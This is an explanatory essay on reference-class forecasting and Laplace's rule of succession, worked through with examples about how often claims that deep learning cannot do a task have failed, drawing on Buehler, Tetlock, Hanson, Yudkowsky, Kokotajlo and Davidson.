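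This removed the bias, so that errors fell equally in both directions, but it did not make individual forecasts more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average in the third group, against 1.8 in the control group. The students' past record was also an imperfect guide. They remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline, and Buehler and colleagues point out that anyone who copied that figure would have been far too pessimistic. In a further study, observers relied more on the past than the students had, and they overestimated how long other people would take.

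The largest body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly political ones between a month and a year away. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarizes the results of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team, which combined forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The organizers used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. On the second year's questions, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and the best individual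 scored 0.14.

The project also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training, which covered comparison classes and base rates among other things. Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four years, by 6% to 12%. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick which of the principles they had used for a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy.

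This is good evidence for the training as a whole, but weaker evidence for the outside view. The volunteers chose when to use a comparison class, and may have done so mostly on questions where a good one was easy to find. In the first year, some volunteers instead got a lesson on building scenarios, finding causes and questioning assumptions, which improved their scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the lesson that included base rates.

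Tetlock's older and smaller tournament, from 1987 to 2003, gave less support to the inside view. All the experts did worse than simple algorithms, including some that just extended the existing trend in each case. Tetlock still advises starting from the outside view and adjusting with the inside view, rather than using base rates alone. As Kokotajlo notes, the later tournament's questions were nearly all short-range and political, so its results don't directly show how well the method works for distant questions about AI.

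### One claim belongs to many classes

Fox could easily choose a class because his colleagues were writing a curriculum and he knew of other teams that had done the same. Most cases are less clear. As the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed in his work on probability, any possible event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ. For example, a 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons could be compared with other 40-year-olds, smokers or runners, and each group has a different death rate.

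Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the account that defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. Saying that "70%" expresses a personal opinion therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the person must still decide which facts about the case to take into account.

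Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but sometimes a claim belongs to two classes and nobody has data on the claims that belong to both. Suppose 90 of 100 past claims about language models have failed, but only 10 of 100 past claims about laboratory work have. A new claim is about language models doing laboratory work, and ten of the past claims belong to both classes. Those ten could be the ten failed claims about laboratory work, or the ten claims about language models that still stand. The two rates are therefore compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% for claims like the new one. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such a case was more information about the overlap.

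Narrow classes have few members, which limits how narrow a class one can usefully choose. If half of all claims of some kind fail, a sample of five will still contain at least four failures 19% of the time, while a sample of 50 will almost never contain 40 or more. One therefore has to choose between a large class of loosely similar claims and a small class of closely similar ones whose observed failure rate depends mostly on chance.

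### Hanson, Yudkowsky and reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether the outside view works for questions about future AI. People who predict something unprecedented often say that nothing in the past resembles it. In a 2005 mailing list exchange, quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005), Hanson suggested collecting predictions that came with this statement and finding out how many came true, and how soon. Those predictions would provide a reference class even for an event that resembles nothing else.

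Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had chosen the class after formulating the question, and with a good idea of what he would find. He asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that there was no ready-made list of cases, so whoever collected them would tend to remember the ones that supported their own view. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view where somebody can look up what happened the last dozen times people tried nearly the same thing. He endorses it without reservation for ordinary projects. In *Planning Fallacy* (2007), he advises people to ask how long similar projects took, ignore what is special about their own, and believe the unwelcome answer.

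Hanson's best-known forecast of this kind uses the history of economic growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and since the industrial revolution the economy has come to double about every 15 years. Each phase was dozens or hundreds of times faster than the one before. Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two in the next phase. He also warned that people would make excuses for why the outside view did not apply this time, as they had during the dotcom boom.

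Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, calls a dispute over which past cases to use for comparison "reference class tennis". The pseudonymous blogger taw had classed the belief in a coming AI revolution with other beliefs in a new world, none of which, according to taw, had ever come true. Hanson had classed the revolution itself with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, whose lesson is that forecasters who expect things to go on much as before look foolish. Each side can propose a new class whenever the last one gives an answer it doesn't like, and the right comparison becomes clear only after the event.

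Yudkowsky's test for a proper reference class is that the new case should be at least as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, with the same kind of causes at work in all of them. A student's next essay passes this test because the student and the work are much the same as last time. Comparing a self-improving AI with farming fails it, because the two differ far more than one student essay differs from another. For such an AI, Yudkowsky would reason about causes instead, accepting that this yields only weak and vague predictions.

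Hanson objected in the comments that nobody was trying to end the conversation. He saw the two views as the ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features that people know to be useful, and inside views relying on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to ask how well each side's concepts had served other people in the past. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to cut off debate, and suggested listing the past events without their labels to see how much they implied. This exercise is useful for claims about what deep learning cannot do, because "Sceptics have always been wrong" is much less impressive if the events behind it are that one program won at chess and another solved a token puzzle.

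Another reply to Yudkowsky is that the inside view does even worse. In the thread under taw (2009), *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw estimated that even a fairly bad outside view was far more reliable than the best inside view one could realistically expect, but also admitted that people can dispute the choice of reference class. Results from planning and politics support the estimate in those fields, but nobody in the thread offered evidence that it extends to new technology. Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky's vague causal predictions had a good record, but said that everyone needed a data set of past questions, with what each style of reasoning had implied at the time.

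Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) argues that engineers don't always need similar past cases to predict well. They landed a spacecraft on the Moon, which no one had done before, by calculating how the parts would behave. The defender of the outside view replies that we trust such calculations because engineers have often been right before. Hanson would presumably agree. The two positions are close here, since both give a detailed argument a lot of weight if arguments of that type have a good record. This is a reason to ask, when weighing a claim about what deep learning cannot do, how often past claims with the same kind of support have failed.

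### Kokotajlo's case against the term

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo ended his 2019 summary by urging people to use the outside view far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that they stop using the term. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys of experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea was too strange to be true. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of things they called inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Evidence from planning and forecasting supports reference classes, and he thought people were using that evidence to justify methods it didn't cover. He has nothing against most of those methods, but wants people to say which one they are using.

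One reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give them up. Avoiding a word is meant to be temporary, a way to recover the idea behind it. The reviewer had also found that the slogan made conversations worse. Another commenter kept using both terms for a distinction that seemed real, between finding patterns (outside) and examining mechanisms (inside), with neither automatically better. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version sensible but stood by his own, and suggested that a poll might show whether the slogan had helped or harmed.

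The broad distinction seems useful, but Kokotajlo is right that the term lends some arguments authority they haven't earned, and his remedy is easy to apply. When someone says that "the outside view" is against a new claim about what deep learning can't do, a reader can ask for the list of past claims and the number that failed. If there is no list, the person is offering a trend, an analogy or a hunch. Any of these may be worth something, but the evidence from the students' theses and the Good Judgment Project doesn't show how much.

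### The same claim in five classes

In an invented example, a chemist announces in December 2026 that by the end of 2031 no agent built on a language model will develop, without expert guidance, a catalyst that beats the best existing one for a particular reaction. The agent may use a robotic laboratory. The chemist cites a theorem about the kinds of calculation a transformer cannot do in a single pass. How often have similar claims failed within five years?

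Nobody seems to have published a count for any of the classes in the table, so the percentages are guesses. They serve only to show how much the answer can vary.

| Class | Why the chemist's claim belongs to it | Guess: share that fail within five years | Chance that the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims since the 1950s that AI will never do something | It denies an ability to AI | 20% | 80% |
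| Claims about language models since 2020 | The agent uses one | 75% | 25% |
| Claims that cite a theorem | The chemist cites one | 20% | 80% |
| Claims about abilities that are cheap to check automatically | An instrument can measure the catalyst's performance | 80% | 20% |
| Claims about physical or open-ended work | It requires months of laboratory work | 30% | 70% |

On these guesses, the claim's chance of holding ranges from 20% to 80%, or odds of 1:4 to 4:1, depending on the reference class. Switching from the class with the lowest estimate to the one with the highest changes the odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, even though the person switching has learned nothing about catalysts or language models.

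For decades AI improved slowly, so claims from the 1960s or 1970s had little chance of failing within five years, even if they failed later. Progress since 2020 has been much faster, which is why the guessed failure rate is higher for recent claims. But this class covers only a few years, and people chose its best-known examples because they failed. A claim that cites a theorem often goes well beyond it, so the claim can fail even when the theorem is correct. Minsky and Papert's proofs about simple networks are still valid, but their doubts about more complex networks turned out to be wrong.

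The argument for distinguishing easy checking from hard checking is that automatic marking makes a vast number of attempts practical. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (September 2026), argues that a famous conjecture is the best possible case, because mathematicians have spent decades making sure that the statement means what they intend, and a proof checker can verify the proof. In most other work, somebody first has to specify exactly what counts as success. Kruer says that this can take far more work than doing the job, and that projects to design a processor typically employ about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. The alternative is for people to review the output, which is slow, and even experts miss things.

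Kruer gives no count of past claims, and the engineering figure is, in the essay's own words, anecdotal. The argument makes it plausible that claims fail sooner when the ability takes little time or material to check, without showing how much sooner. It also helps in choosing which past claims to compare with the chemist's. An instrument can measure a catalyst automatically, but every measurement uses up materials and hours of laboratory time, so an agent can't make millions of attempts as it can with a proof. The time and materials needed for each attempt limit training and search, and in this respect the chemist's claim resembles others about physical work much more than it resembles claims about mathematics. A reader who accepts this reasoning will give little weight to the 20% in the table, and will have decided this by thinking about causes, as Yudkowsky said would be necessary.

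### How to count

The best protection against reference class tennis is to write down the rule for membership before looking at any outcomes. For example, the class might include every statement in a certain magazine between 2018 and 2021 that AI or some kind of AI could not do a named task. The rule should also define what counts as one claim. Taelin said at various times that GPTs would never solve his puzzle with seven, twelve or twenty tokens, and treating these as three cases would count one argument three times. The criteria for failure should be written down too. Marcus's 2022 essay was wrong if he was predicting that progress would stall, but not if he was saying that scale alone would be insufficient, so whoever does the counting could score it for either side. It is better for one person to extract the claims in their original wording and for another, who doesn't know the aim of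 the exercise, to judge the outcomes.

Fixing a rule in advance does not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because people often know roughly what they will find. Somebody who picks "claims about language models since 2020" has already heard about the embarrassingly wrong ones. It is therefore better to use an existing collection assembled for some other purpose, or a class that both sides of a dispute agreed on before the count.

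The count should also include claims that still stand. People often share lists of things experts wrongly said AI would never do, but rarely share lists of tasks that someone correctly said AI couldn't do and that it still can't. The problem is worse for claims without a deadline. "AI will never do this" can be proven false at any time but can never be proven true, so counting only settled claims always gives a failure rate of 100%.

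The solution is to give every claim the same amount of time to fail. Suppose a collection holds ten claims from 2020 and ten from 2025. Within five years, five of the older claims failed and five did not. Four of the newer ones have already failed, and six are undecided. Dropping the undecided claims gives a failure rate of 64% (nine out of 14), which is too high because the newer claims could be counted early only if they failed. The proper five-year rate is 50%, based on the ten older claims alone. The newer claims still help show how many claims fail in their first year.

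It also helps to record whether anyone has tested a claim. Many people try to make models prove theorems, because a test costs little and success brings attention. Far fewer will pay for a year of laboratory work to refute a chemist's claim about what models cannot do. A claim can survive because it is true or because nobody has tested it, so if few claims have been refuted in fields where testing is expensive, that is weaker evidence for a limit than it seems.

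Because there is no agreed class of past claims to use, a reader should try several and report the range of estimates. A range of 25% to 80% shows that the outside view has settled little and that the final estimate will have to depend mostly on the details of the case. If five reasonable classes all gave between 60% and 70%, the reader could be much more confident in the starting estimate. However, the classes overlap, so five similar answers are not five independent pieces of evidence. Laplace's rule is the usual starting point for turning a count within one class into a probability.

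The best class of past claims for comparison is usually one whose members rest on the same reason as the new claim. Taelin inferred a permanent limit from the failures of the models he had tried. Any new claim based on today's failures, whether about puzzles or chemistry, can go wrong in the same way when a better prompt or the next model succeeds. Other claims about chemistry may rest on different reasons, such as the price of equipment. A class defined by its reason is closer to Yudkowsky's barrel, because similar causes decide whether its members fail. It also lets us check, as Hanson wanted, how well a way of thinking has worked before. The chemist's claim rests on a theorem and the difficulty of laboratory work, so it needs two counts, one of claims that extend a theorem to practice and one of claims based on the difficulty of physical trial and error.

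### Do the sceptics' past errors predict future ones?

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that we can learn much from the sceptics' record. They accept that deep-learning researchers have often proved sceptics wrong. In the 1980s, neural networks already had most of the core ideas that make them work today but lacked data and computing power. Researchers who remember being right about this tend to dismiss any new doubt as another outsider's mistake. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles have changed from technical to "socio-technical" ones, which depend on people and institutions as well as on machines. Chess and Go have a clear right answer, whereas a team of data scientists working on car finance struggled even to define what their system should predict. Real settings also produce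 endless unusual cases, and in medicine or driving one failure can be catastrophic.

This objection applies Yudkowsky's barrel test, with the sceptics' errors as the barrel. It is sound against anyone who counts the failed claims about games and image recognition and applies that rate directly to hospitals, but it doesn't rule out reference classes in general. Narayanan and Kapoor take an outside view themselves, using engineering products as their reference class instead of predictions about AI. They observe that such products often need five or ten years to get from a successful prototype to the mass market, and they expect AI to be no exception.

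Narayanan and Kapoor's line between clear and messy fields is harder to draw than it looks. They count some language-processing tasks as clear, along with chess. One commenter objected that language as a whole is nothing like a board game and looks well defined only to people who know little about it. The commenter meant to criticise the AI field, but the objection also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If language is messy, then language models have already made great progress in a messy field, and at least some of the sceptics' errors were about messy problems, which were supposed to be different. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, since no field has clearer right answers than formal mathematics.

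Whether past sceptics' errors count against a new claim depends on why they made them. If they were wrong because they lacked data on how much more computing power would help, their error has no bearing on a hospital's reluctance to install a system. If they were wrong because they assumed the failures of the models of their time were permanent, a new claim about medicine based on the failures of today's models is suspect too.

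Counting past claims could test the objection directly. Suppose we had 40 claims that were at least five years old, half about tasks with clear right answers and half about messy ones. If 16 of the 20 clear claims failed within five years but only 6 of the 20 messy ones did, then Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the pooled failure rate of 55% is misleading, because the rate is 80% for clear tasks and 30% for messy ones. If the numbers were 16 and 15, the distinction would make almost no difference, and the sceptics' overall record would apply to messy tasks too. The count would also need to include whether anyone had seriously tested each claim. If nobody had seriously tested 9 of the 14 messy claims that still stood in the first case, then 6 of the 11 tested claims failed, which is again about 55%.

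## What starting probability does Laplace's rule give?

If three similar claims have all turned out to be false, the observed rate is 100%, but nobody should be certain that a fourth will be false too. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the eighteenth century that avoids this mistake. After k successes in n trials, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (k+1)/(n+2). Here a false claim counts as a success, so three out of three gives a 4/5 chance that the fourth claim is false.

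People apply the rule to a list of claims to estimate how likely the next one is to be proved wrong. They also apply it to the number of years a single claim has survived to estimate how much longer it will last. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the assumptions fail in different ways.

### Deriving the rule

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing the evidence.

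The formula can be derived by dropping points at random on a line of length 1. The first point is a marker, and its distance from the left end is p. Each trial drops another point and succeeds if that point lands to the left of the marker, which happens with probability p. After n trials, the marker and the n other points divide the line into n+2 gaps. If we know only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If k trials have succeeded, k points lie to the left of the marker, and so do k+1 of the gaps. The chance of another success is therefore (k+1)/(n+2).

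Calculus gives the same answer. After k successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives p a probability density proportional to pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the mean of that distribution is (k+1)/(n+2).

Someone who knows something about p can start from a different prior. Beta priors are the most convenient family, and they weight each value of p in proportion to pᵃ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁻¹. The chance of success on the next trial is then (k+a)/(n+a+b), as if the person had already seen a successes and b failures. Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* also gives a version that sets both to ½, which some statisticians consider less informative. The two differ little here, since ten falls out of ten give 92% under Laplace's rule and 95% under the other.

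A beta prior also lets a reader combine a small class of close matches with a large class of loose ones. Suppose that two of six claims closely resembling a new one have proved false, as have 75% of the claims in a much larger and looser class. Laplace's rule ignores the larger class and gives 3/8, or 38%. A reader who thinks the larger class should count for as much as eight close matches can set a to 6 and b to 2, which gives 8/14, or 57%. Choosing eight is a judgement about how alike the classes are, but the prior makes that judgement explicit.

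With enough data, the prior hardly matters. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys showed this for a very wide range of priors in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919). If 200 of 600 close matches had fallen, both calculations would give between 33% and 34%. But nobody has 600 close matches for a claim about deep learning, and with only six, the prior can move the answer by 20 percentage points.

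### Ten claims out of ten

Suppose a reader has collected ten resolved claims of one kind, and all ten were wrong. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next claim of that kind will also be wrong, so it starts with an 8% chance of being right.

Laplace's rule makes any particular new claim likely to fall, but it does not imply that such claims always fall. If all n past claims have fallen, the chance that the next m all fall is (n+1)/(n+m+1). After ten falls out of ten, the chance that at least one of the next eleven claims will stand is therefore 1/2.

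Suppose the reader's list contains six more claims that nobody has yet refuted. If all six eventually hold, the record is ten falls out of 16, and the rule gives 11/18, or 61%. If all six fall, it gives 17/18, or 94%. A reader who expects half to fall gets 14/18, or 78%.

Leaving out the six unresolved claims amounts to assuming that they will fall as often as the resolved ones did. If each has an 11/12 chance of falling, the expected number of falls is 5.5, and (10 + 5.5 + 1)/18 is again 11/12. This assumption is hard to defend for claims without a deadline, since they can be resolved only by falling. The low figure of 61% comes from assuming that claims still standing today will never fall, which is too generous to claims made last year. Giving every claim the same number of years to fall removes most of the problem, and the range then shows how much the claims still within that period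 could change the estimate.

The ten refuted claims may also be weaker evidence because they are not all independent. Perhaps six were claims that language models could not solve various kinds of puzzle, three were claims that they could not write working programs, and one was about image generation. If a single new model refuted all six puzzle claims, they are closer to one observation than to six. Counting each group as one case leaves three cases instead of ten, and Laplace's rule then gives 4/5, or 80%.

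This correction assumes that the claims within a group are perfect copies, so that once one has fallen, the others add no evidence. The original count assumes that the claims share only the chance p. The truth is normally somewhere between, and the formula accepts any number, so a reader who counts the ten as about five independent claims gets 6/7, or 86%. The unresolved claims also need to be grouped. If the six of them amount to two independent cases, the range runs from 4/7 (57%) to 6/7 (86%).

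A record of ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a starting probability of 6% to 43% that the new claim will hold up. The 6% comes from treating all 16 claims as independent and expecting them all to be proved wrong, and the 43% comes from grouping them and expecting the unresolved ones to hold up.

### How long should a surviving claim go on standing?

The rule also applies to a single claim if each year counts as a trial. If people have tried and failed to refute the claim for N years, the chance that it will be refuted next year is 1/(N+2), and the chance that it survives t more years is (N+1)/(N+t+1). A claim that has survived nine years has a 2/3 chance of surviving five more and an even chance of surviving ten more, so as a rough guide, a claim will last about as long again as it already has.

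But a trial doesn't have to be a year. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Both want the chance that the next decade will also have none. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, or 67%, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

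They disagree because a uniform prior means something different for decades than for years. The first seismologist began by giving a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. The second began by giving each year a 1/2 chance of being quiet, to be raised after every quiet year, which gives a quiet decade a starting probability of only 1/11. Neither based these starting probabilities on anything known about earthquakes.

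Sevilla and Erdil remove the unit by dividing time ever more finely. If the observed period T contains N trials, the chance of no event in a further period t is (N+1)/(N+1+Nt/T). As N grows, this approaches

1/(1 + t/T)

which is the same whether one measures T and t in days or decades. Both seismologists now get 1/2, and the claim that has survived nine years has a 64% chance of surviving five more.

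The formula still assumes that the event is possible and won't take especially long to happen. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when we have good reason to expect a long wait, or when the forecast period is much longer than the observed one. For example, the formula would give a one-month-old claim an absurdly low chance of surviving five years, less than 2%.

T should measure how long people have been trying to do what the claim says is impossible. The absurdity comes partly from using the age of the claim instead, which is usually weak evidence about whether the claim is true. If laboratories have already worked for four years on agents that might refute the chemist's claim about catalysts, T is four years, even if the chemist made the claim today.

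Sevilla and Erdil also extend the formula to repeated events, so it can be used to forecast whether any claim on a list will soon be refuted. If S claims were refuted during a period T, the chance that no more are refuted during a further period t is (1 + t/T)⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾. Four refutations in eight years give a 33% chance of none in the next two. But if the reader chose to start the period at the first refutation, that one should not count, because the period was certain to include it. For example, a count of the sceptics' defeats "since Deep Blue" should leave out Deep Blue. Leaving out the first of the four refutations reduces S to 3 and raises the chance to 41%.

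### A prior with some information in it

The most thorough criticism of the plain rule comes from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson used the rule to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. After 64 years without success, the rule gave a 20% chance in 2020 that someone would succeed by 2036.

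Davidson then applied the rule from the position of the Dartmouth researchers in 1956. It would have given them a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, or 99% in the first ten if each trial is a month. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Since the rule starts out far too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after 64 failures. He gives the example of a person who guesses that a month-old building will stand for about another month, despite already knowing that most buildings last for decades.

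His remedy is to choose four inputs deliberately:

- the date when serious effort began
- the definition of a trial
- the chance that the first trial would succeed
- the number of "virtual successes", which determines how fast failures lower that chance

If the first trial had a chance of 1/γ and there are α virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(γ + n/α). This corresponds to a beta prior with a equal to α and b equal to α(γ−1). Suppose the first year had a 1 in 100 chance. After 50 failed years, the chance is 1 in 150 with one virtual success. With ten it falls only to 1 in 105, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1 in 600. Davidson finds the update to 1 in 150 the most reasonable and mostly uses one virtual success.

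The chance for the first trial makes the most difference, and Davidson estimates it from several reference classes. He lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures were solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year. From these and two other classes he chooses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for AGI, with a central figure of 1/300, and he calls all the arguments fairly weak. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the results depend very heavily on the choice of classes. This prior uses more information than Laplace's, but it is still open to the old dispute about which cases to compare.

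A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial", and because the chance of success on that trial would tell us nothing about later ones. The first objection is fair, but one can choose the first-trial chance without imagining such a trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial chance of 1/γ means an even chance of success within γ−1 trials. A reader can therefore estimate how many years of serious work a task like this would probably need, and calculate the first-trial chance from that. The second objection is harder to answer.

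Davidson also questions whether a trial should be a year. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power, or compute, have grown enormously, so a year in the 2010s probably achieved more than a year in the 1960s. He tries defining a trial instead as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because the effort needed could be ten or ten thousand times the effort already made, and equal percentage steps spread the probability over that range. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher effort and 15% with compute. After combining them and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrives at 8%.

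These figures deliberately leave out everything people knew in 2021 about what AI systems could do, so they were not complete forecasts then and are even less complete now. The method is still useful for showing where a starting probability comes from.

### The same claim in years and in compute

One example is the claim that no AI system will match people at virtually every cognitive task. Counting in calendar years, the claim had held for 64 years by 2020, and we want to estimate the probability that it would be proved false in the next 16, by 2036.

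For compute, Davidson starts from what one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, so compute had gone through nearly 18 tenfold increases. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. Compute would then go through another 3.3 tenfold increases in his cautious case, where the most expensive run costs $100 million, or 6.3 in his aggressive case, where it costs $100 billion.

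| Measure of effort | Survived by 2020 | Still to come by 2036 | Chance of falling, time-invariant rule | Chance of falling, Davidson's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 years | 16 years | 20% | 4% |
| Compute, cautious spending | 17.7 tenfold increases | 3.3 | 16% | 7% |
| Compute, aggressive spending | 17.7 tenfold increases | 6.3 | 26% | 13% |

The figures in the last column use a first-year chance of 1/300. For compute, they are also based on the assumption that doubling total research effort is worth as much as doubling compute five times. Davidson's higher central estimate of 15% for compute includes other methods, some of which start counting much later.

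Under the time-invariant rule, measuring effort in compute instead of years makes only a modest difference. If compute grew by the same factor every year, both measures would give the same chance that the claim fails, because the ratio of future to past effort would be the same. Using compute gives a higher chance only if its growth speeds up. In the cautious case, growth slows down, so the chance is slightly lower than it would be using years.

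The switch matters more with Davidson's prior. His 1/300 describes a typical research field, whose workforce grows by about 4% a year. Compute was growing far faster, so AI was getting through its trials more quickly than a typical field would. The choice of prior matters at least as much as the switch, since replacing the uninformative rule with Davidson's prior divides the calendar-year figure by almost five. If two people use this method and disagree about a limit claim, a good first check is whether they disagree about how hard the task looked at the beginning.

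Davidson also argues that 64 years of failure can't by themselves make success in the next 16 years very unlikely, since even the plain rule gives it a 20% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 1% must have thought from the start that the task would take centuries, and should defend that belief directly.

### Why "never" gets a probability of zero

None of these priors can support a claim that deep learning will *never* do something. If a claim has stood for N years, its chance of surviving t more is (N+1)/(N+t+1), which shrinks to zero as t grows, however large N is. The uniform prior spreads its probability over all values of p between 0 and 1, so the single value p = 0 gets none, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

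The same problem affects any law without exceptions. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, use it as their main example because a uniform prior still gives the conjecture a probability of zero after all those confirmations. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes this seemingly neutral prior as denying, without evidence, that any general law is ever true.

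The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to the difficulty in 1918, using a finite class of things such as the balls in an urn. If the first m of n balls drawn are black, the chance that all n are black is (m+1)/(n+1), which is low unless most of the balls have been drawn. According to Zabell (1989), people at the time saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify generalisation by probability, and it helped prompt the early work of Wrinch and Jeffreys. In 1919 Wrinch and Jeffreys agreed that no such law could become reasonably probable from experience alone, and wrote that "some further datum is required". In 1921 they proposed giving the law its own probability before any evidence is seen.

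For a limit claim, this means putting some probability on success being strictly impossible and spreading the rest over the other values of p. If success is impossible, n failures in a row are certain. If it is possible and p has a uniform prior, the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n+1), by the same reasoning as before. The likelihood ratio is therefore n+1 in favor of impossibility.

Suppose a reader gives strict impossibility a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. After nine serious attempts fail, the odds become 10:9, a probability of about 53%. The task then has a 47% chance of being possible, and if it is, the tenth attempt succeeds with probability 1/11, so the overall chance of success is about 4%. Laplace's rule without the lump of probability on impossibility would give 9%. Including the lump also raises the chance that the next five attempts all fail from 67% to 84%.

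The jump from 10% to 53% depends both on the lump and on the assumption, which Davidson criticized, that the first attempt had an even chance of succeeding if the task was possible. If that chance was only 1 in 10, then with one virtual success, nine failures only double the odds of impossibility, and its probability rises to 18%. With a 1 in 50 chance, it rises to 12%. Repeated failure is therefore strong evidence of impossibility only if early success would have been likely for a possible task. Davidson found the same with AGI. With a 20% starting probability that AGI was impossible, 64 years of failure raised it to 23% if the first year's chance of success was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10.

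Arbital argues that "always" and "never" are natural possibilities and deserve extra weight, but it doesn't justify 10% or any other figure. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used 50% as a default, and with that starting point nine failures would make impossibility 91% likely. For AGI, Davidson prefers 10% to 20%, partly because human beings prove that general intelligence is possible. That argument is weaker for a claim about deep learning, because brains don't show what gradient descent can produce. The right weight for impossibility also depends on how the claim is worded. A bare network that must answer in a single step may well have strict limits, but it is much harder to believe that no system with any trained part could ever do a task that people do every day.

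The philosopher John Norton thinks that such calculations often produce spurious precision. In his view, a precise probability is justified only when the facts of the case are precise enough to support it, and otherwise the number may just be a product of an unsuitable method. His warning applies to the 53%, which is better replaced by a range. If the lump on impossibility is between 5% and 20%, and the chance of first-attempt success if the ability is possible is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, then after nine failures the probability of impossibility is between about 10% and 71%. Anywhere in that range, the claim is neither nearly certain nor improbable enough to dismiss.

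### What counts as a serious attempt?

A failed attempt is stronger evidence for a limit the more likely it was to succeed if no limit existed. Someone who types a question into a chatbot, gets a wrong answer and gives up has barely tested the claim. If only three of the nine attempts above were serious, the odds of impossibility rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%.

Victor Taelin's token puzzle shows that even many failures may provide almost no evidence of a limit. A reader who counted each failure before the prize as a trial would have become nearly certain of a limit that better prompts soon disproved.

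A serious attempt should use one of the best systems available, have enough time and money for the task, and be made by people who want it to succeed. It should also differ in some important way from earlier attempts. If nine teams give the same model the same instructions, their failures count as roughly one trial, which raises the 10% only to 18%. But researchers often don't publish failures, so there can be more serious attempts than anyone has heard of. Twenty-nine failures instead of nine would give 77%.

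It is often unclear when serious attempts began. Davidson counts from a time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of later success. Suppose someone in late 2025 wanted the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a year. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859, and the time-invariant rule with T at 166 years gives 0.6%. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 makes T three years and the chance 25%. Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof by November 2026. One success doesn't show that 25% was right, but it does show the danger of counting a century and a half of human failure as failure by machines.

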